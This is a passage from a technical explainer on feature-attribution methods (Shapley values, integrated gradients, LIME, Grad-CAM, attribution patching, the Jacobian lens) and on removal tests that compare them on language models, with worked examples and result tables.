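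The effect of removing a feature can depend on which other features are still there. Shapley values, which come from game theory, handle this by averaging over every order in which we could add the features to the baseline. For *d* features, the score of feature *i* is

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [f(S and i) − f(S)],

where *S* runs over all sets of features that exclude *i*, and f(S) is the output when the features in *S* have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values. The factor in front is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. With two features, the score of the first is the average of its effect when the second is absent and its effect when the second is present.

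For f = x₁x₂ at (2, 3), the output is 6 and the derivatives are 3 and 2, so gradient × input gives (6, 6). Occlusion also gives (6, 6), because setting either feature to zero removes the whole output. For integrated gradients, the derivatives at a fraction α of the way from zero to the input are 3α and 2α. These average 1.5 and 1, and multiplying them by 2 and 3 gives (3, 3). Shapley values are also (3, 3), because each feature contributes 0 when added first and 6 when added second, for an average of 3.

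For the earlier saturating function, 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) at (1, 1), gradient × input gives (0, 0) because both derivatives are zero, and occlusion gives (0, 0) because removing either feature leaves the output at 1. Integrated gradients gives (0.5, 0.5), because both derivatives are 1 for the first half of the straight line from (0, 0) to the input and 0 for the second half. Shapley values are also (0.5, 0.5), because whichever feature we add first raises the output by 1 and the other adds nothing, and we average over the two orders.

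| method | x₁x₂ at (2, 3) | 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) at (1, 1) | x₁²x₂ at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gradient × input | (6, 6) | (0, 0) | (2, 1) |
| occlusion | (6, 6) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| integrated gradients | (3, 3) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.67, 0.33) |
| Shapley values | (3, 3) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| output, which is 0 at the baseline | 6 | 1 | 1 |

In the product, removing either feature makes the output zero, so occlusion assigns the full output to each feature and the scores sum to 12. In the saturating function, either feature alone is enough to produce the full output, so occlusion gives both a score of zero. Gradient × input agrees with occlusion in both cases because the output changes at a constant rate as one feature goes to zero. Integrated gradients and Shapley values split the total change equally between the features because the two play the same role.

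Which score is more useful depends on the question. In the earlier scan example, either of two spots was enough for a diagnosis. The occlusion score of zero is useful to a doctor who wants to know whether the model would still make the diagnosis without the left spot. But zeros for both spots would mislead a doctor who wants to know what the diagnosis is based on. Conversely, a Shapley value of 3 for x₁ in the product doesn't mean that removing x₁ would lower the output by 3.

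All four methods give different scores for x₁²x₂, the last column of the table. Shapley values use the output only at the four combinations of present and absent features, where x₁² equals x₁, so the square doesn't affect them. Integrated gradients uses the slopes between those points, which are larger for x₁ than for x₂.

Computing exact Shapley values requires the model's output for every subset of features, which takes 2²⁰ (about a million) runs for 20 features. SHAP is a family of methods that estimate these values, usually by replacing absent features with values from other examples in the data and averaging the results. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) sampled 500 subsets and 100 training examples for their experiments on tabular data, or about 50,000 combinations per prediction.

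SHAP's scores also depend on how the replacement values are chosen. One version draws them without regard to the remaining features, which can create a patient with an impossible combination of measurements. Another draws them from cases that match the remaining features, which is more realistic but harder to estimate. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two versions generally give different Shapley values unless the features are independent.

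### LIME and Grad-CAM

LIME fits a simple model to the original model's behaviour around one input. It makes many copies of the input with some features switched off, runs the model on each, and chooses the constant *a* and the weights *w* that minimise

Σ_z π(z) · (f(x_z) − a − Σ_i w_i z_i)².

Here z_i is 1 if feature *i* is on and 0 if it is off, x_z is the altered copy, and π(z) counts copies closer to the original more heavily. The scores are the weights *w* of the linear model that best imitates the network on these copies. In practice, LIME also penalises large or numerous weights.

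The scores depend heavily on π. For the product x₁x₂ at (2, 3), the output is 6 with both features on and 0 for the other three combinations. If all four combinations have equal weight, the best-fitting scores are (3, 3), the same as the Shapley values. If the combination with both features off has almost no weight, the scores approach (6, 6), the same as occlusion. The same change in weights moves the saturating function's scores from (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 0). KernelSHAP uses the same kind of regression, with weights that make the scores equal the Shapley values.

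Grad-CAM scores positions in a late convolutional layer instead of input features. Each channel *k* of that layer responds to some pattern and has an activation A_kp at each position *p*. Grad-CAM averages the derivative of the class's logit over all positions to get one weight per channel, g_k, and then computes

ReLU(Σ_k g_k A_kp)

for each position. Enlarging the result to the size of the image gives a coarse heatmap of the regions whose patterns support the class.

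Grad-CAM is close to gradient × input with a layer's activations as the input, but it averages each channel's derivatives over positions before multiplying. Suppose a channel has activations of 4 and 1 at two positions, with derivatives of 0.5 and 1.5. Gradient × input gives 2 and 1.5. Grad-CAM uses the average derivative, 1, at both positions and gives 4 and 1. If the rest of the network averages each channel over the image and applies a linear layer, each channel's derivative is the same at every position, and the two methods differ only in Grad-CAM's final ReLU.

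The table summarises what each method needs for one prediction. A pass is one forward or one backward run of the network.

| method | complete? | baseline | access to the model's internals | number of passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gradient × input | in bias-free ReLU networks, not in general | zero, unless we choose another | gradients | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| integrated gradients | yes, up to numerical error | yes | gradients | *m* forward, *m* backward |
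| occlusion | no | yes | none | *d* + 1 forward |
| Shapley values | yes | yes, one or many | none | 2ᵈ forward for one baseline, fewer with sampling |
| LIME | no | yes, for features that are off | none | 1 forward per altered copy |
| Grad-CAM | no | no | activations and gradients of one layer | 1 forward, part of 1 backward |

Occlusion, Shapley values and LIME work even if a company only lets outsiders send inputs and see outputs. Gradient × input needs the weights, or at least software that returns gradients.

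### Methods as local approximations

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) describes eight attribution methods as approximating a model with a linear function near one input. In this framework, the methods differ in which altered copies of the input they use (the neighbourhood) and how they measure the mismatch between the model and the linear function (the loss).

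For gradient × input, the neighbourhood consists of scaled copies ξx, where ξ is a random number between *a* and 1. The loss is the squared difference between the gradients of the model and the linear function, taken with respect to the number that multiplies each feature. By the chain rule, the model's gradient for feature *i* is x_i · ∂f/∂x_i(ξx). The constant that minimises the average squared difference from a varying quantity is its mean, so the best weight is

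w_i = x_i · mean of ∂f/∂x_i(ξx).

With *a* = 0, this is integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros. As *a* approaches 1, the copies approach the input and the weight becomes gradient × input. For the product x₁x₂ at (2, 3), each weight is 3(1 + a), which rises from 3 to 6. For the saturating function at (1, 1), the weights fall from 0.5 to 0 by *a* = 0.5.

Adding random noise to the input instead of scaling it, while keeping the same kind of loss, gives SmoothGrad. As the noise shrinks to zero, SmoothGrad becomes the raw gradient. LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion switch features on and off and compare outputs instead of gradients. Occlusion fits the scheme less neatly because its linear function has to match the drop in the output rather than the output itself.

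Han and colleagues leave out Grad-CAM because it uses gradients of logits, which can be unrelated to the model's predictions. But any method that uses logit gradients has this problem, including gradient × input. A more convincing reason is that Grad-CAM assigns its scores to positions in a hidden layer.

Han and colleagues also propose choosing between methods by testing whether they return *w* when the model is linear, f(x) = w·x. The raw gradient and SmoothGrad do, but gradient × input, integrated gradients and occlusion return each weight multiplied by its feature's value. For continuous data, Han and colleagues therefore recommend the raw gradient, SmoothGrad or a modified version of the others. Their modification to gradient × input removes the multiplication, which leaves the raw gradient.

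That advice suits someone who wants the model's sensitivities, but the products are right for someone who wants contributions. For a network that predicts life expectancy from 20 facts about a country, methods that return products gave similar scores to one another. They were better at finding unimportant features when the test replaced features with zeros, while the raw gradient and SmoothGrad were better when the test added noise.

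Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. However well a linear explanation fits the model in one neighbourhood, there is another where its worst error is at least as large as the smallest worst-case error any linear function could achieve over all inputs. The proof finds the input where the explanation's error is largest and builds a neighbourhood that contains it. The theorem implies that no attribution method is best until we specify which changes to the input matter. It doesn't imply that an explanation is poor for its intended purpose, because the input used in the proof may be far from any the user cares about.

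### The impossibility theorem

Completeness sounds like a safeguard, but Bilodeau and colleagues, whose paper appeared in the journal *PNAS* in 2024, prove that it can make scores useless for a common purpose. Many people use attributions to predict what would happen if a feature changed somewhat, such as whether a higher income would improve a loan applicant's chances. The theorem has four premises:

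- The method is complete, so its scores sum to the output minus the average output over the baselines.
- The method is linear. If the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.
- Some of the baselines lie outside the range of values that the user is asking about.
- The possible models include functions that behave in any chosen way within that range and consist of straight pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this.

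Two single-feature models show why the theorem holds. One is f(x) = x, and the other is g(x) = 3x − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5), which rises to 1.5 at x = 0.5 and then falls. Both output 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the input x = 1, so any complete method must give the feature a score of 1 in both. But raising the feature slightly above 1 raises the output of f and lowers the output of g. If the feature is income, someone reading the score can't tell whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower the output.

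With more features, linearity lets us use the same construction for one feature at a time. Bilodeau and colleagues show that we can bend a model outside the range of interest to give the feature any score we like, while its behaviour inside the range stays the same. Suppose a user then tries to tell two kinds of behaviour apart from the score alone. The theorem says that

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1,

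where specificity and sensitivity are the user's worst-case chances of being right when the model shows one behaviour and when it shows the other. Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½ = 1, so no way of reading the scores is guaranteed to do better than a coin. This applies to integrated gradients and SHAP, which are complete and linear.

The theorem is about what we can't learn from an attribution method's scores when the method has both properties, as integrated gradients does. Sarpong and Commey misdescribe it as showing that no attribution method can have a small set of reasonable properties at once. The problem arises even for a function as simple as *g*, which has only one bend. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) nevertheless describes the theorem as an unsurprising result about linear models failing to capture complex functions, and offers its own theorem about simpler functions.

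Gradient × input satisfies linearity, since the derivative of a sum of separate functions with respect to one feature involves only that feature's function. It isn't complete on general networks, so the theorem doesn't directly apply. In the example, it gives 1 for *f* and −1 for *g*, which correctly distinguishes them. It is complete in a bias-free ReLU network for a baseline of zeros, but such networks don't meet the theorem's premise about possible models. With a single positive feature, their output is always a straight line through zero, so they can't represent *g*, which needs a bias of −0.5.

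Gradient × input can be uninformative even though the theorem doesn't cover it. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the raw gradient can always detect whether a model is sensitive to a small enough change in a feature. Gradient × input can too wherever the feature isn't zero, since dividing the score by the feature's value gives the gradient. For larger changes, both can fail. For example, a third model that matches *f* up to x = 1.05 and then falls steeply has the same score as *f* at x = 1, but raising the feature by 20 per cent affects the two models very differently.

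The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't show how often trained networks behave this badly. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output more than lowering it would, and whether small changes to the feature would make the output vary more than small changes to 80 per cent of features would. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. On the tabular datasets, the raw gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better, but on images, where each feature was a single pixel, every method was close to guessing. They didn't test gradient × input.

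Their alternative is to run the model on many altered inputs and look at the outputs. This works by construction but can be slow. In their example, which limits how steeply the model's output can change, it takes about 20,000 runs to detect a dependence on ten watermark pixels more than 90 per cent of the time. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) reaches a related conclusion, that explanations of single predictions reveal nothing definite about a model unless we also know that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable across nearby inputs.

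### Attribution patching and RelP

Language model researchers often want to know which internal components, rather than which input words, produced an answer. One way to find out is activation patching, where we run the model on an original prompt and on an altered one that should have a different answer, then replace one component's activation in the original run with its value from the altered run. The change in the output measures that component's effect. Each component needs its own forward pass, so patching every component is slow for a model with hundreds of thousands of neurons.

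Attribution patching estimates all these effects with one backward pass. If *h* is a component's activation on the original prompt, h′ its activation on the altered prompt, and *L* the output of interest, often a difference of two logits, the score is

(h − h′) · ∂L/∂h,

with the derivative taken on the original prompt. This is gradient × input with an activation as the input and h′ as the baseline.

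We can try this on the small bias-free network. At (2, 1) the hidden units are 1, 3 and 0, and A − B is 3. At (1, 2) the hidden units are 0, 3 and 1, and A − B is −4. Since A − B = 3h₁ − 4h₃, the scores are 1 × 3 = 3 for h₁, 0 for h₂ and (−1) × (−4) = 4 for h₃. They sum to 7, the change in A − B between the two inputs. The third unit is off for the original input, so a baseline of zero would have given it a score of zero, even though A is higher than B partly because that unit is off. The scores are exact here because the outputs are linear in the hidden units. In a deep model, later layers can make them inaccurate.

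Relevance patching, or RelP, keeps the difference h − h′ but replaces the ordinary derivative with a coefficient computed with rules like those of layer-wise relevance propagation. Like the detached Jacobian, this is meant to stop normalisation, gates and attention from distorting the backward pass.

By September 2026, methods that learn which components matter had outperformed these estimates on at least one benchmark. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) learn a score for every component. They train the scores so that the model keeps its original answer when only the highest-scoring components keep their original activations and the rest take theirs from the altered prompt. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark tests rankings in much the same way, on four language models with up to 8 billion parameters. On its official leaderboard, the new method scored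 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up.

On the public test set, it also did significantly better than tuned versions of gradient × activation, integrated gradients and activation patching. The baselines listed in the paper include AttnLRP and GIM, which modify the backward pass as RelP does, but not RelP, so it is less clear how RelP compares with learned scores. Arora and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the benchmark's main measure. It can far exceed 1, because removing components that oppose the answer can strengthen that answer, and it mostly reflects performance when many components remain.

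Attribution patching still takes much less compute than learning scores, which requires thousands of training steps. The two approaches are also closely related. Arora and colleagues prove that the first gradient used to train their scores is itself a gradient × input score, computed on a partly patched model and shifted so that the average score is zero. Further training corrects this estimate by testing larger groups of components together. Learning the scores also follows the advice of Bilodeau and colleagues to start from a specific task, because the practitioner chooses what the training optimises.

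### The Jacobian lens

Like gradient × input, the Jacobian lens multiplies a Jacobian by a vector, in this case an intermediate activation in a language model. It shows which words the activation disposes the model to say, rather than scoring input features. Gurnee and colleagues introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

At each layer, they compute the Jacobian of the model's final hidden states with respect to that layer's activation. They average it over token positions, including the effect on later tokens, and over 1,000 prompts, to get one matrix *J* for the layer. To read an activation *h*, they compute

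softmax(W · norm(Jh)),

where norm is the model's final normalisation and *W* is the matrix that turns its final hidden state into logits. The result is a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the highest-scoring tokens serve as a description of the activation. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, for example, the lens picked out "halfway" and "done", neither of which appeared in the prompt or the answer.

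Gradient × input scores each feature by its own product of gradient and value. The Jacobian lens adds such products together when it computes *Jh*, so the result no longer shows which parts of the activation mattered, let alone which words in the prompt. Gradient × input also uses the Jacobian at the input being explained, while the lens averages Jacobians over many contexts to separate what an activation generally makes the model likely to output from how the model uses it in one prompt. Even in a network where the Jacobian at an input reproduces the output exactly, the averaged Jacobian generally would not.

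## Which score best predicts the effect of removing inputs?

Researchers usually run a removal test to compare attribution methods on trained networks. They delete the features that a method scores highest, run the model again and measure how far the output falls. The tumour experiment that replaced the ten highest-ranked genes was a test of this kind.

### How a removal test works

1. Score every feature for one output, such as the log-probability of the correct next word.
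2. Sort the features from the highest score to the lowest.
3. Replace the top 5 per cent with a stand-in, such as zeros, and record how much the output changes.
4. Repeat with the top 10 and 20 per cent.
5. Combine the changes into one number and average it over many inputs.
6. Do the same with features in random order, to see how much of the fall any removal would cause.

Step 5 often uses the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. Suppose a model gives the correct word a log-probability of −0.5, and removal has these effects:

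| tokens removed | change, method's order | change, random order |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −2 | −0.4 |
| 10% | −3 | −0.6 |
| 20% | −5 | −1.0 |

If we join the points with straight lines, the area for the method is ½ × 0.05 × (−2 − 3) + ½ × 0.10 × (−3 − 5) = −0.525, and the area for the random order is −0.105. Dividing by the width of the range, 0.15, gives average changes of −3.5 and −0.7. A more negative number is better here, though some papers reverse the sign.

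A removal test uses only the order of the features. Scores of 100 and 1 give the same result as scores of 2 and 1, so we can't use the test to check whether the scores add up to the output or have the right size. The result also depends on whether we sort by signed or absolute scores. A word that strongly counts against the answer comes last in a signed ranking and near the top in an absolute one, and removing it raises the output.

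A related test keeps the highest-scored features and removes the rest. The two tests can disagree. For example, a scan might have two diseased spots and one irrelevant region. A good ranking puts both spots first, and a poor one puts the irrelevant region between them. The table gives the model's output, which is 1 for the whole scan.

| | remove top 1 | remove top 2 | keep top 1 | keep top 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
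| either spot is enough, good ranking | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| either spot is enough, poor ranking | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| both spots are needed, good ranking | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| both spots are needed, poor ranking | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When either spot is enough, only removal exposes the poor ranking. When the model needs both, only keeping does.

### Inputs the model never saw

A photograph with a fifth of its pixels blanked out is unlike anything in the training data, so a drop in the model's output may come from the lost evidence or from the unusual image. The random order in step 6 corrects for this only partly, because scattered blank pixels and one large blank patch depart from the training data in different ways.

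Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) address this objection in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* with a procedure called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They replaced the highest-scored pixels in every training and test image with the average colour, trained a new network on the altered images, and measured its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on altered images, a fall in accuracy should mean that the removal destroyed useful information.

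Retraining made a large difference. Even with a random 90 per cent of the pixels replaced, a retrained network still classified more than 60 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly. Removing the pixels chosen by the raw gradient, Guided Backprop or integrated gradients reduced accuracy no more than removing random ones, and often less. Ordinary SmoothGrad didn't help, but two variants did much better than chance. One squares the gradients before averaging them, and the other takes their variance over the noisy copies. Shah and colleagues used a variation that compares networks retrained on the highest-scored pixels with networks retrained on the lowest-scored ones.

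However, ROAR tests the data rather than the original network. Suppose a network recognises dogs by a watermark in the corner of each dog photograph, and a map correctly highlights the watermark. If we delete the watermarks and retrain, the new network can learn to recognise the dogs themselves. Accuracy barely changes, so the map scores poorly even though it is correct.

The shape of the removed area can also reveal the answer. Gradient × input mostly highlights the ink of a handwritten digit. If we replace the ink of a 3 with grey, the picture contains a grey 3, which a retrained network can easily learn to recognize. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) make this objection in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. ROAR also takes a lot of compute, since each method needs a new network at every level of removal. The recent language-model comparisons described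 below don't retrain the model, so the objection about unfamiliar inputs applies to all of them.

### Earlier tests on text and Atari games

*A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova et al., 2020) compared gradient methods, including gradient × input, with occlusion, LIME and Shapley value estimates on three text datasets and three types of network. Gradient methods did best overall, but the effect of masking words was only one of several criteria. Another was agreement with the words that people had marked as important, and a model needn't rely on those words.

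Saliency methods can also be tested without removing inputs. In *"Will You Find These Shortcuts?"*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2022) added artificial tokens to training texts so that the tokens determined the label. They checked that the trained model used this shortcut, then tested whether each method ranked the added tokens first. For BERT, a widely used language model, the length of the raw gradient worked remarkably well, while the dot product of the gradient and the embedding did much worse.

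The theoretical reasons to prefer the dot product didn't carry over to a trained model in this case. This may be partly because BERT adds each word's embedding to others that encode its position, then normalises the sum before the first layer. The gradient's dot product with that sum is always zero, for the reason given earlier. Its dot product with the word's embedding alone can be nonzero, but is still a poor measure of how much the word matters.

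*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) compares raw gradient maps with removal-based maps for game-playing agents by visual inspection. To make the removal-based maps, the researchers blurred one small patch of the screen at a time and recorded how much the agent's action scores changed. These maps highlighted compact objects such as the ball and the paddle, while the gradient maps were scattered and hard to read. A removal test with the same blur would have favored the removal-based maps, because each of their scores is already the effect of a removal.

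### Three directions for the Jacobian

Liu and colleagues made the most extensive of the recent comparisons on language models. They score each token by the length of *v*ᵀ*J*_t, the measure of sensitivity introduced earlier, and propose three choices for the direction *v*. In the table, *y* is the final hidden state after normalisation, and *W* is the matrix that turns it into logits.

| name | direction *v* | what the score measures |
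|---|---|---|
| Semantic Scope | the row of *W* for one chosen word | sensitivity of that word's logit |
| Fisher Scope | the direction in which a small shift of *y* changes the predicted probabilities most | sensitivity of the whole prediction |
| Temperature Scope | the direction of *y* itself | sensitivity of the model's confidence |

Semantic Scope is the length of the raw gradient of a logit. It differs from gradient × input only in that it doesn't multiply the gradient by the embedding.

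Fisher Scope needs a way to measure a change in all the probabilities at once. The usual measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when nothing changes and positive otherwise. Its gradient at the current input is therefore zero for every token, and we have to use second derivatives. With *p* for the vector of probabilities, the second derivatives with respect to *y* form the matrix

F = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W,

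and Fisher Scope takes the eigenvector of *F* with the largest eigenvalue. The software can compute *F* from the logits, so the method still needs only one backward pass. If just two words are plausible, the eigenvector points along the difference between their rows of *W*, and the score is proportional to the length of the gradient of the difference between their logits. A term common to all the logits therefore cancels, which removes one of the faults of scores based on a single logit.

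On 1,000 passages, one eigenvector accounted for an average of about 37 per cent of the total sensitivity in *F*. Yet using 256 eigenvectors improved the removal results only slightly, and it required 256 times as many backward passes.

Temperature Scope relies on the fact that lengthening *y* multiplies every logit by the same factor. For example, if a hidden state of length 1 gives two words logits of 1 and 0, the first word's probability is 0.88 at length 2 and 0.99 at length 5. However, the final normalisation in these models fixes the size of the hidden state, then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned factor. If all those factors were equal, the length of *y* would never change and every token would score zero, so the score depends on how unequal the factors are.

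Liu and colleagues illustrate Temperature Scope on strings of numbers that a LLaMA model has to continue. When the numbers came from a chaotic weather model, the highest scores fell on earlier stretches that resembled the most recent one. When they came from random movements with no repeating pattern, the highest scores fell mostly on recent numbers.

### Results for six language models

Liu and colleagues ran the removal test on two models each from the LLaMA-3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 families, with 1 to 4 billion parameters. They used 1,000 passages from each of two datasets. LAMBADA contains story passages whose last word is hard to guess without the full context. IWSLT2017 pairs German sentences from talks with English translations, and the model has to predict the last word of the English. They zeroed the embeddings of the highest-scored 5, 10 and 20 per cent of tokens and computed the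 AOPC from the log-probability of the correct word.

The method labeled Input × Gradient takes the Euclidean norm of the products of embedding and gradient, not their signed sum. Integrated gradients also takes a norm, and it uses 20 steps from a baseline of zeros. In the table, more negative values are better, and the standard errors are 0.01 or 0.02.

| model and text | random | integrated gradients | gradient × input (norm) | Semantic Scope | Temperature Scope | Fisher Scope |
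|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 1B, stories | −0.26 | −1.19 | −1.28 | −1.30 | −1.32 | −1.32 |
| LLaMA-3.2 1B, translation | −0.30 | −1.04 | −1.04 | −1.06 | −1.09 | −1.08 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B, stories | −0.23 | −0.69 | −1.12 | −1.16 | −1.17 | −1.17 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B, translation | −0.19 | −0.61 | −0.77 | −0.78 | −0.76 | −0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, stories | −0.35 | −1.71 | −1.72 | −1.68 | −1.86 | −1.77 |
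| Qwen2.5 1.5B, translation | −0.25 | −1.36 | −1.35 | −1.24 | −1.38 | −1.38 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, stories | −0.29 | −1.39 | −1.39 | −1.34 | −1.55 | −1.41 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, translation | −0.20 | −1.12 | −1.11 | −1.01 | −1.20 | −1.15 |
| Gemma-3 1B, stories | −0.42 | −0.69 | −1.56 | −1.64 | −1.66 | −1.67 |
| Gemma-3 1B, translation | −0.41 | −0.87 | −1.36 | −1.30 | −1.29 | −1.39 |
| Gemma-3 4B, stories | −0.29 | −1.50 | −1.70 | −1.78 | −1.78 | −1.81 |
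| Gemma-3 4B, translation | −0.18 | −1.34 | −1.17 | −1.06 | −0.99 | −1.20 |

The paper describes the AOPC values as averages over the removal levels, but its printed formula doesn't divide by the width of the range. The values are therefore safer for comparing methods than for working out how far a probability fell.

In each row, Liu and colleagues compared the best Scope with the better of the two established methods, passage by passage. The Scope did significantly better in 10 of the 12 rows. One comparison was inconclusive, and integrated gradients did better on Gemma-3 4B translation. This comparison slightly favors the Scopes, because it picks the best of three new methods but the best of only two old ones from the same results. But Fisher Scope alone also has a better average than gradient × input in all 12 rows. Its lead is small, between 0.02 and 0.11, and both methods are far ahead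 of random removal.

Fisher and Temperature Scope do surprisingly well, given that neither uses the correct word and the test measures only that word's log-probability. The paper's explanation is that the tokens that move the whole prediction are also the ones the likely words depend on. Another possible reason is that the rival methods differentiate the correct word's logit, while its log-probability also depends on every other logit. The comparison doesn't include gradient × input computed for the log-probability, which might be a fairer rival.

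Semantic Scope and gradient × input both use the gradient of the same logit, so comparing them isolates the effect of multiplying by the embedding. Multiplying helped in six of the twelve settings, including all four Qwen settings, and hurt in the other six, including all four LLaMA settings.

Integrated gradients, which takes about 20 times as much computation, was clearly worse than gradient × input in six settings, within 0.01 of it in five, and better in one. On LLaMA-3.2 3B stories, the value was −0.69 for integrated gradients and −1.12 for gradient × input, but on Gemma-3 4B translation the values were −1.34 and −1.17, respectively.

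To find out why integrated gradients often did badly, Liu and colleagues plotted the gradients along its path in one example. Near the zero baseline, the gradients were large and mostly on the first few tokens, whatever the words were. Language models tend to attend heavily to the start of a text regardless of its content, which is called an attention sink. The steps near zero dominated the average along the path, and the word that decided the prediction got a low score.

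### Zeros or padding tokens

Liu and colleagues repeated the whole test, replacing the removed inputs with the embedding of a padding token, which fills unused space, instead of zeros. They left the token's position visible to the model.

| model and text | stand-in | random | integrated gradients | gradient × input (norm) | Fisher Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 3B, stories | zeros | −0.23 | −0.69 | −1.12 | −1.17 |
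| | padding | −0.34 | −0.77 | −1.32 | −1.37 |
| Gemma-3 1B, stories | zeros | −0.42 | −0.69 | −1.56 | −1.67 |
| | padding | −0.63 | −0.81 | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| Gemma-3 4B, translation | zeros | −0.18 | −1.34 | −1.17 | −1.20 |
| | padding | −0.14 | −0.42 | −0.43 | −0.46 |

On LLaMA, the ranking is the same whether removed tokens are replaced with zeros or padding. On Gemma, the gap between integrated gradients and gradient × input nearly disappears with padding. With zeros, gradient × input led by 0.87 on Gemma-3 1B stories and trailed by 0.17 on Gemma-3 4B translation, but with padding the two methods are within 0.01 of each other. The tokens and their scores are the same in both versions of the test, so the difference must come from how Gemma responds to the replacement.

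A Scope still had the best or joint-best average in all 12 settings, which supports the paper's main claim. But the one significant win for integrated gradients depends on using zeros. Liu and colleagues suggest that integrated gradients may have done well on Gemma because most of its layers attend only to nearby tokens. That explanation would also have to account for why the win disappears with padding.

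### A study with the opposite result

On the larger Llama-3.1 8B, integrated gradients beat gradient × input on every dataset that Jantsch and colleagues tested. They measured the probability of the correct next token in two ways, again replacing removed tokens with zeros. Disruption is the probability after removing the highest-scored tokens, so lower is better. Recovery is the probability when only those tokens are kept, so higher is better. Both are areas under a curve, and the total score is recovery minus disruption.

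The three datasets are short factual sentences to complete, questions about a paragraph (SQuAD), and film reviews to classify. The table gives the totals.

| method | facts | questions | reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| random | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| raw gradient | 10.80 | −3.27 | 0.06 |
| gradient × input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| average attention | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
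| layer-wise target propagation | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

On facts and reviews, gradient × input was barely better than a random order. On questions, it was much better than random, but integrated gradients did about twice as well, with lower disruption (17.92 against 34.07) and higher recovery (79.53 against 63.22). Integrated gradients also beat gradient × input on Llama-2 7B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen2.5 32B, although both methods had lower totals than random on Qwen2.5 32B. Averaging the attention from the last token to each earlier one beat both methods on all three datasets and required no derivatives.

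Several differences could explain why this study and the previous one disagree about integrated gradients. Jantsch and colleagues did not remove special tokens from the factual sentences, and on the other two datasets they removed only words from the paragraph or the review. If integrated gradients wrongly gives high scores to the start of the prompt, these restrictions would hide the error.

The measures also differ. When a word's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.09, its log-probability drops by 2.3, and it drops by the same amount when the probability falls from 0.09 to 0.009. The first fall in probability is 0.81 and the second is only 0.081. Making an already unlikely word less likely can therefore count as a large effect in a test that uses log-probabilities, but it counts for almost nothing in a test that uses probabilities. Neither study varied these choices one at a time, so we can't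 tell which of them matters.

### What the frozen gradient leaves out

Jantsch and colleagues propose layer-wise target propagation, which is closely related to gradient × input. The method starts from the row of *W* for the correct word, passes it backwards through the network, and takes the dot product of the result with each token's embedding. Like the detached Jacobian, it treats the normalisation denominators as constants. But at attention weights and gates, it splits the credit between the content that passes through them and the computation that sets them, with half for each by default.

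This directly tests how much is lost by freezing the attention weights and gates, which the section on completeness could only illustrate with small examples. When all the credit followed the content, as in a detached Jacobian, the total on film reviews was 27.44. It rose to 38.26 when the credit was split equally between the content and the attention weights and gates, and fell to 6.54 when the weights and gates received all of it. (These totals and the table come from separate sets of runs.) Freezing therefore preserved most of the useful ranking in this test but missed a substantial part of what mattered.

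Jantsch and colleagues also measured the gap between the sum of the scores and the logit on 200 factual sentences. Relative to the logit, the average gap was 1.01 for gradient × input and 0.73 for their own method. A gap of about 1 would result if the scores summed to roughly zero. Gradient × input is thus very far from complete in a modern language model, as we would expect from the algebra of normalisation layers.

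### AttnLRP on real mistakes

The tests so far concern which inputs support a correct answer, but a developer may be more interested in a wrong one. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied errors that small Qwen3 models made on tests of mathematics, programming, instruction following and long assistant tasks. They identified the token where an answer first went wrong and a better alternative, then attributed the difference between their logits to the prompt tokens.

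In 60 cases, they masked the highest-scored tokens until the model no longer ranked the wrong token first.

| method | average number of tokens masked | cases where the top choice changed |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% |
| conservative propagation | 2.0 | 100% |
| raw gradient | 3.7 | 96.7% |

In one example, the model had to write a travel plan without commas but used a comma anyway. The raw gradient gave its highest scores to words such as "Japan" and "Shakespearean", while the other two methods highlighted the instruction about commas.

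The two better methods amount to gradient × input with a modified backward pass. Tan and colleagues compared them with the raw gradient rather than ordinary gradient × input, so their results don't separate the benefit of the modified pass from that of the multiplication. A "fix" also doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because the model may replace one wrong token with another. Still, the result is useful for debugging models. Masking two tokens leaves most prompts nearly intact, so the objection about unfamiliar inputs is less serious here than in a test that removes a fifth of the text.

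### How much text the test leaves

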